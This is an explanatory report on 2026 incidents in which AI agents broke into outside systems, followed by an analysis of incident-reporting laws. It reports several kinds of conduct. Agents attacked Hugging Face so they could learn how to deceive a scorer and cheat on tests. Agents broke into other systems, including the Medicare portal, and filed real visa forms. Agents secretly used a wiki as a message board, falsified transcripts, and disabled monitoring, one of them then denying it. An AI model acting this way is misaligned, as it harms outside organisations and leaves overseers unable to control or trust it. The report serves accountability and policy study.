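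The two companies connected the breach to OpenAI's agents by comparing records, without having to explain any model's output. OpenAI found login credentials for Hugging Face among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the breach. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out with the research group Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at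 least one, and copied four private code repositories. They also misused an account and an application belonging to customers of two other companies. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that agents could read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI's systems. OpenAI says none of its customers' data was affected.

### Why the agents attacked

Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved before:

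(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

So the agents that looked for help were mostly those with little or no legitimate way to succeed.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without doing the tasks, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained a code and fail them for cheating. METR infers that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents looking for solutions online, though it also describes their concern about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents obtained the codes, and the attack did not improve their scores.

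The evidence for this motive comes from the agents' messages to one another and their visible reasoning. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then added "Yet goal solution." The agents wrote this while they were deciding what to do, but they may still have left out things that influenced them, as models did with planted hints in experiments by Chen and colleagues.

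OpenAI reviewed its training records to understand why the models were disposed to go so far. It found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had rewarded some of this cheating. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the models' behaviour. It lists three other patterns: persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on one another's goals.

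### The outside investigation

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them the messages from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth.

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and the researchers concentrated on the final week. The investigation did not cover the earlier events in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or how OpenAI had investigated the incident. METR also did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, which it had not seen before publication. Its findings are therefore strong evidence of what the agents did, but the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI to judge whether its staff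 should have acted on the warnings in May and June.

The agreement let METR describe its general terms, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR had included more than 100 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning in a private report to OpenAI, and OpenAI allowed thirty of them in the published report. METR also says it worried that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

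The datasets did not include all of the agents' activity, and they contained so much text that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though METR saw this only on a small scale. These problems could affect the exact counts but are unlikely to change the finding that hundreds of agents took part.

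Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. Without them, outsiders can't tell how clearly OpenAI had told the agents which systems were off limits. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

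### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI's researchers asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research spending on medicine. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body. On 19 June, it then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

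Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened after the break-in. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, during a review of billions of old runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived, and the government told the public on 24 September.

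The announcement came 97 days after the break-in. OpenAI did not notice the break-in for up to 54 days, then knew about it for at least 29 days before telling Australia. The government had OpenAI's email for the last 14 days before the public was told. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised both the delay and the use of a general mailbox. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

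### Anthropic's four break-ins

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the review covered 141,006 test runs, began on 23 July and had found three break-ins by the next day, the earliest from April. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, though it could reach only two at first, and neither had noticed anything. It disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July.

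The review missed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, and the agent did not find all of them. Staff found the case in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which has agreed to investigate all four cases. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

In each test, Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts did not specify which systems were off limits. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed. An internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped once it concluded the company was real. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus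 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

In July Anthropic judged the first three cases to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning the models had not departed much from what their developer wanted. The models had written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic accepted that they believed this. Anthropic withdrew its July judgement in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, saying it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements.

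Anthropic changed its view after experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with edited evidence. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier part of the transcript were much more likely to take it as a sign of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, which the company calls biased reasoning.

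Anthropic could not establish what Mythos 5 had believed. The company's interpretability tools gave only weak evidence that the model's statements sometimes differed from its internal state. Anthropic also searched the training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause.

Misconfiguration alone does not explain every case. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI (2026) disclosed the same day that two outside testing partners had found its models acting beyond the intended limits of their tests.

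### Visa forms, a wiki and switched-off monitors

Some agents caused trouble without breaking into anything, and a monitor built to catch hacking could easily miss what they did. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the case to the government before disclosing it in October. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October.

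From mid-May, OpenAI's agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, which they used as a message board. Outside researchers published the evidence in September, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Both that article and Nolan's (2026) *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* report that OpenAI had known for weeks. OpenAI replied that there was no clear standard for reporting this kind of misbehaviour.

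Later that month OpenAI began to publish such cases under its own framework. The first six included attempts to hide mistakes and fabricate data, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. By 16 October the list had grown to 19, most of them from May or June. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of the newest cases "critical" but found and disclosed them only months after they happened.

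Meta's models also hacked real systems during testing before release, Axios reports. Google confirmed that Gemini got into three companies' systems during tests, The Indian Express reported in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*).

Two cases from October were confined to OpenAI. On 3 October, an agent doing a repair switched off automatic alerts to the security team because it interpreted an earlier instruction not to send messages as covering them. On 6 October, OpenAI discovered that an agent moving a program to a new setup had removed its monitoring and then told the user it had not. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI has no "satisfying explanation" for this behaviour, though it may be a harmless form of persistence.

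The table sets the main cases side by side. A dash means that no date or cause is given in the accounts above.

| Case | Who noticed | Delay before those affected knew | Delay before the public knew | Cause given | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | At most 5 days, or 9 for who was responsible | 5 days, or 10 for OpenAI's role | Cheating, persistence, unauthorised communication, shared goals | How far training caused it |
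| Medicare portal | OpenAI, reviewing old runs | 83 days | 97 days | Agent without the usual safeguards kept trying to get data | Why a research task led to a break-in |
| Anthropic's first three | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Up to 4 months | Up to 4 months | Misconfiguration, biased reasoning, recklessness | Where the biased reasoning came from |
| Anthropic's fourth | Anthropic, in August | Up to 8 months | Up to 8 months | Misconfiguration | Most of the model's behaviour, not yet studied in depth |
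| Visa applications | Anthropic | – | About 5 months from the first | Practice form failed to load | Why the model used the real form |
| Meta and Google | – | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI's monitoring cases | OpenAI | No outside system involved | About 2 weeks | Routine instructions taken as permission | Why the agents did it, and why one denied it |

### What opacity explains

Most of the delays had ordinary causes. OpenAI's staff saw an alert and let the test run on, one team's observation did not reach the people in charge, and a notice to a government went to a public inbox. Anthropic and its testing partner did not check whether a supposedly closed environment was closed. An interpretable model would not have corrected any of these mistakes.

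OpenAI says that the Hugging Face agents were highly explicit in their visible reasoning, even about their attempts to deceive the scorer. OpenAI already had an automatic review system for its public products but had not applied it to these tests. When it later ran the system on some of the July runs, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first cases published under OpenAI's new framework, though such a list can include only incidents that someone has looked for.

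Still, an accidental internet connection would not lead an ordinary program to break into a company. The developers left these openings partly because they had not foreseen what their models would do with them, and they could not predict it by inspecting the models' weights. Anthropic's audits before release had not detected misalignment this severe. The company had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real, just as OpenAI had no test for GPT-4o's flattery.

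Opacity also makes it hard to tell whether a fix has worked. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result does not show what they would do on a real system. One of Anthropic's new monitors would also have missed the original Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

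The October cases show the problem most clearly because OpenAI noticed them quickly and knew what the agents had done, but could not say why. Better monitoring helps people notice such incidents sooner, but it does not explain why the agents acted as they did.

### How far to trust the developers' accounts

The records are good enough to establish the order of events, the scale of the Hugging Face attack and whose agents were responsible. Outside researchers checked much of the evidence on the order and scale, and two companies' logs agree on whose agents were responsible. The motive is a reasonable inference from a large amount of text. The explanation that training led to the behavior is weaker, because it rests on OpenAI's analysis of data that the outside researchers' review did not cover.

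Both companies argue that their public products are much safer than the models in these tests. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its public models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three main break-ins. The companies ran these tests themselves, after they knew what to look for, but removing safeguards plausibly made a large difference.

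Anthropic also thinks the behaviour in its break-ins is unlikely when nobody has told the model to attack something. The other cases make this less reassuring, because the Medicare agent was researching public spending, the visa model was filling in a form, and the agents that disabled monitoring were doing routine coding work.

The developers deserve credit for finding most of these cases themselves and telling organisations that had noticed nothing. Otherwise, the public might know only of a breach at Hugging Face by an unidentified AI system and some strange edits to a German wiki. Anthropic searched its records only because of OpenAI's disclosure, and found a break-in from three months earlier. If a developer has reported no such cases and no such search, that is poor evidence that its agents behave better.

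## How incidents lead to rules, and what must be reported

In most of the 2026 cases, the developer decided when to tell people outside the company. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google kept quiet about Gemini's break-ins for nearly two months, until *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Governments responded by demanding faster disclosure, but California and the European Union had already passed reporting laws before any of these break-ins. Lawyers disagree about whether those laws covered them.

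### Focusing events

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for an event that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland, who developed the idea in *After Disaster* (1997), describes such events as sudden and fairly rare, and says they cause harm or suggest that greater harm could follow. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at about the same time.

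Lawmakers can deal with only a few problems at once. A disaster can move a problem up their agenda, and it gives people who already wanted a change an argument and an audience. Birkland compared decades of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their effect depended heavily on whether organised groups were ready to use them.

The history of other technologies fits this fairly well. In 1937 an American company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and more than 100 people died. A reform bill had been before Congress since 1933, and in 1938 Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Congress had also failed for more than a decade to agree on an oil pollution law, but it passed one within 18 months after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989.

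The law that follows an accident may also fit it poorly. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. Congress responded in 1962 with a law best known for requiring proof that drugs work, although the problem with thalidomide was that it was unsafe. Examples like these also overstate how often accidents lead to laws, because people tend to forget the disasters that didn't.

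Some AI harms are more likely than others to lead to rules. A robotaxi crash is sudden and visible, but the patients that Epic's sepsis model missed looked like isolated cases until researchers counted them. Opacity therefore affects which harms reach lawmakers, and secrecy affects when they do. The Medicare break-in could have no political effect in Australia for 97 days because the public didn't know about it.

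### From incident to government action

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, is the clearest case of a government punishing incomplete disclosure. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise showed it footage ending with the first stop, and that the department learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection, but had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

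The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, so it is unclear whether the footage alone would have led to the suspension. Cruise later paid $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator over incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 under an agreement with prosecutors in which it admitted filing a false report.

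California needed no new law for this. Officials had a second source for the facts, and they could take Cruise's cars off the road at once by suspending its permits. Developers of language models need no comparable permit to train or test a model, so a regulator who suspects a developer of leaving something out has less to threaten it with.

California's SB 243, on companion chatbots, is a better example of deaths leading to a new law. The mother of the 14-year-old Character.AI user who died by suicide sued the company in October 2024. A state senator introduced the bill three months later, and the mother campaigned for it. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI over his suicide, and the governor signed the bill that October. The law's requirements closely match the alleged harm. Operators must have a procedure for conversations about suicide, including referral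 to crisis services, and must regularly remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot isn't human.

From July 2027, operators must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many of these referrals their chatbots made. News reports cannot provide these figures, but the figures will count only the times a safeguard worked. If a chatbot failed to recognise most users in crisis, its operator would report few referrals, which could be mistaken for a sign of safety.

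The United States responded to the 2026 break-ins with demands and guidance. In late September, six companies signed a White House accord that committed them to four layers of controls and audits, Fischer and Presta report. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed visa applications on a real government website, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer, the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for these disclosures. The next day, three federal agencies responsible for standards and cybersecurity (NIST, the NSA and CISA) published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents.

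The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the means of human oversight. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. Events in which an adversary directed the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page, belong in a different category. A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. OpenAI's agents reaching the internet in late May, despite the company's restrictions, would probably have been a control incident by itself, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

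The task force's demand came within days of Anthropic's disclosure, which strongly suggests that the incidents led to it. The earlier break-ins more plausibly prompted the guidance than the visa forms did, since three agencies would struggle to write and agree on such a document in a week. Neither the demand nor the guidance created a general legal duty. Merken and Scarcella explained in September, in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026), that no federal law broadly requires developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. A bill in Congress would require reports of attempts to evade human oversight.

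In Australia, OpenAI apologised for its handling of the Medicare breach and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. By November, Information Age had reported that the government planned a crackdown on AI. As with Cruise, the delay in telling the government had become a separate complaint from the break-in.

### Laws that came before the accidents

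Lawmakers can pass an AI law without a dramatic accident to prompt it. In the EU and California, they acted on harms they expected as well as harms that had already happened. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in May 2024. California's governor signed SB 53, the state's law on the most advanced AI models, in September 2025. Both laws came before the earliest of the agent break-ins that Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed, which took place in January 2026.

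An accident also does not guarantee stricter rules. The EU's law postponing most duties for high-risk systems is dated 8 July 2026, and the attack on Hugging Face peaked from 11 to 13 July. The timing is only weak evidence that the EU ignored the attack, because the delay was already settled. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that the Commission proposed it in November 2025, negotiators agreed on it in May, and both lawmaking bodies had approved it by 29 June. To respond to the attack by changing the delay, lawmakers would have had to reopen a finished law on duties that mostly concern other kinds of AI system.

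Writing reporting laws before the accidents had a disadvantage, because drafters had to guess what the accidents would look like. California's drafters mostly imagined deaths, injuries and catastrophes. The incidents of 2026 were instead break-ins that physically hurt nobody but revealed that developers had lost track of their agents. These incidents may matter most for how governments revise existing laws.

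### What developers must report

The four main duties differ in what triggers a report and how quickly the developer must send it.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to a "serious incident" | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authority where it happened; the EU's AI Office for some systems | No right to see reports; confidentiality rules apply |
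| AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | As for Article 73 |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from public records law; anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
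| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same as SB 53, from January 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The report goes to the state, not the public |

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also starts in 2027 and sets a 72-hour limit.

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Unlike the American definitions, this one would cover discrimination like that in the Dutch benefits scandal, as a breach of fundamental rights. But the reporting procedure begins only after the developer decides that an incident is serious, and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, an early legal analysis, questions whether different people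 would judge seriousness in the same way.

Article 55 sets no reporting deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models does. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists limits of two days for disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and up to 15 for other cases. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), developers who sign the code also promise updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

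Article 73 of the EU AI Act lets a developer send an incomplete first report and finish it later. The developer must investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the fault. It may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause before it has told the authorities. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. The American state laws, by contrast, require little more than a date and a brief summary, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

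The maximum penalties also differ. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* puts the maximum fine for failing to report under the AI Act at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the AI Act maximum would be $300 million. The maximum under California's law is $1 million per violation.

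### Whether Article 73 already applies

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act formally still applies from 2 August 2026, the date in the original Act. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* gives the same date. The amending law postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which cover how systems are classified as high-risk, what standards they must meet, and what their developers and deployers must do, and Article 73 is in another chapter.

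However, the duty to report applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules the EU postponed include those for deciding which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, no system legally counts as high-risk, so developers probably have no duty to report.

The exemption for high-risk systems already on the market supports the same conclusion, because under the amended Article 111 it covers everything in the Act except the bans. Taken literally, this means the developer of a hiring tool on sale today doesn't have to report serious incidents, and still won't have to after December 2027 if it doesn't change the tool's design.

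A court might prefer a reading that gives Article 73 some effect now. The Commission could also settle the question in its guidance on the article, which was due in August 2025. It consulted on a draft that September but had not published a final version by the summer of 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the reporting duty should help to detect risks early and build public trust. For now, Article 73 is in force but seems to require few reports, if any.

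Article 55 avoids this problem because it concerns general-purpose models, so it doesn't depend on the definition of a high-risk system. It has applied since August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that officials said that under California's law it was not. Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar but more hesitant conclusion in July, before much of the evidence was public.

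SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the laws in New York and Illinois use the same list. Three kinds require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The attack caused no such harm. The remaining kind does not require harm, but an incident must meet all three of its conditions.

First, the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. In July it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide anything. Arnold and Llerena could imagine an innocent explanation, that the agents had simply used every available means to solve the task. METR later found plans by the agents to deceive the scorer, as well as falsified records, which made this explanation less plausible. A lawyer could still argue that a test's scorer is not one of the developer's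 "controls".

Second, the deception must have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The incident probably meets this condition. The agents were being tested, but OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill on set tasks, not to find out whether agents would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.

The third condition, that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that nearly every improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible damage to some extent, and that a break-in with limited costs and no injuries falls far short of mass harm. Someone more worried about these systems might reply that hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack without instructions is the kind of warning the law should capture. The wording allows both readings, but the developer applies it first and has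 an interest in the narrower one.

Opacity makes a definition like this especially hard to apply, because whether a model was deceptive depends on why it acted, and often nobody can establish that at first. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation when one of its agents falsely denied having removed its own monitoring in October. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are meant to produce this information, so a law shouldn't make having it a condition for reporting. A reporting trigger based on observable facts, such as an agent entering a system its operator had not authorised it to use, would avoid much of this difficulty.

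In Europe, OpenAI did notify the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta think the Act arguably doesn't cover the attack, since it led to none of the four outcomes. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they aren't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

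A future incident could fall outside the Act under Article 2, which exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. If OpenAI's test had involved only the unreleased internal model, and not GPT-5.6 Sol as well, the company would have had a stronger argument that the Act did not apply. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape from a test environment, and *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach. Exempting such incidents would be strange, because companies often test their most capable models with the fewest safeguards.

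Although lawyers still disagree, the AI Office has already acted. It decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were insufficient and asked both companies for more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Its questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by mid-November the AI Office was also briefing the Act's advisory forum on AI incidents.

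OpenAI has not treated every incident the same way. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company filed no formal report about another security incident, known as RubyGems after a service for sharing code in the Ruby programming language. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but the duty to report does little for a regulator that learns of incidents by other means.

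Ordinary American disclosure rules do not cover every AI incident. Merken and Scarcella explain that publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require notice when certain personal information leaks. A break-in in which an AI agent takes a company's code can fall outside both kinds of rule if it exposes no personal data and does not affect investors.

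### When the clock starts

A short deadline may achieve less than it seems to, because it usually starts only when the developer becomes aware of the incident. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare break-in by 12 August. If the break-in had been reportable under the American laws, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 15 August and California's 15 days on 27 August. Either deadline would have been a clear improvement on 10 September, when OpenAI wrote to Australia, but neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the break-in.

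Such a report would also have gone to officials in New York or California. The incident-reporting rules in these laws don't require a developer to warn the organisation its agent broke into, which may need the information most. Hugging Face found its breach itself, but at least two of the organisations that Claude broke into had noticed nothing.

A reporting deadline that starts when a developer becomes aware of an incident can also give the developer a reason not to look for incidents. Anthropic found its fourth case because it kept transcripts and later reviewed them. A company that deleted its records, or never searched them, would have had nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar problem when a duty to report depends solely on a risk assessment. If the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, a company can avoid reporting by doing it badly or skipping it.

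### GovAI's seven proposals

GovAI published its brief on 18 September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack but before Australia announced the Medicare breach. Its seven proposals for the American state laws and the EU's rules would each address a weakness that the 2026 cases exposed.

| Proposal | A case where it would matter |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | An OpenAI team saw agents using an unapproved message board in May |
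| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The Hugging Face attack began in a test, and a model never meant for release did most of it |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious cases | OpenAI set the period that METR and Redwood Research investigated |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent was responsible | Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it, but not which one |
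| Specify which data developers must keep | OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by reviewing old runs |
| Pilot safe harbours for early and candid reports | METR worried that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Anthropic searched for break-ins only after OpenAI's announcement |

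Extending the law to internal use would probably make the most difference, since the main break-ins all happened during tests or internal research. Near-miss reporting would have helped in the Hugging Face case only if the May warning had reached the right people at OpenAI and they had understood it. A legal duty to report might have led OpenAI to set up a better internal channel, but it would not by itself have made the warning look important.

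Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to investigate incidents and to specify what a report must contain, because the reports agencies receive contain too little information. They list what outsiders needed to know about the Hugging Face attack, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how their safeguards differed from those of public models, and whether there had been earlier warnings. A state agency that receives a date and a short summary could not answer any of these questions. OpenAI and METR later answered some of them, but OpenAI has not published the agents' instructions.

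Reported information must also reach someone who can act on it. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI, because the federal government is usually better placed to deal with a threat to national security. The AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with countries outside the EU under a suitable agreement. Without such arrangements, a report about a danger to everyone could stay with one agency that lacks the staff and authority to respond.

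### Burden, exposed weaknesses and candour

The burden of reporting depends mainly on how often reportable events happen, and nobody knows how often near misses do. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts in its second search. If one in a million contained a near miss, there would be about 480 to report. At one in 100,000, there would be about 4,800, more than three times the number of incidents that the AI Incident Database had collected by mid-2026. A small agency could not investigate that many and might leave a serious warning unread.

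Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers report most incidents periodically, when they can group and anonymise them, and give rapid notice only of the worst. While a company is still stopping an attack, a simple notice would be enough at first. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine reporting systems from other dangerous industries, considers how mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels can work side by side. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) favours voluntary reports because they could inform policymakers without holding back useful technology. Under a purely voluntary system, however, developers who cooperate attract more criticism than those who say nothing.

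A second objection is that a report explaining how an agent got into a system may help criminals do the same. This justifies keeping technical details confidential until someone has fixed the fault, but not withholding them from the regulator or the victim. Permanent confidentiality would also prevent outside experts from asking useful questions. Arnold and Llerena note that such experts, including employees of rival companies, raised many of the most useful questions about the Hugging Face attack because the discussion took place in public.

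The objection about candour is harder to answer. Hoefer points out that the most useful report explains what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it, which is also what someone suing the company would most want. A developer's lawyers will therefore want a vague report. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission accepts that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This doesn't stop anyone from using the facts in the report, however.

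A safe harbour gives more protection. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes that the law shield companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers in a voluntary scheme could pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. American aviation has long had a similar safe harbour. Pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and the regulator will usually waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Accidents and crimes don't qualify.

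If reporting brings immunity, a company could escape responsibility for careless testing by confessing to it promptly. Lawmakers could avoid this by barring the use of the report against the company in court while still letting victims sue and prove the facts from other evidence. That would reassure developers less than full immunity, and the right to sue would help victims little where the report contains the only evidence. Lawmakers could also follow aviation, which excludes accidents from protection, and protect companies that report near misses but not those that report break-ins that harm someone. Any version should require the report to be complete. Under that rule, Cruise would have had no protection, because its report to the federal regulator left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

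## Company secrecy and duties to disclose

Authorities learn what has gone wrong from incident reports, which are usually confidential. To judge a model before anything goes wrong, outsiders need facts such as what data it was trained on, how its developer tested it and what people use it for. Developers still decide most of what the public learns about them. When researchers last scored developers on disclosure, the average company disclosed less than half of what the researchers looked for.

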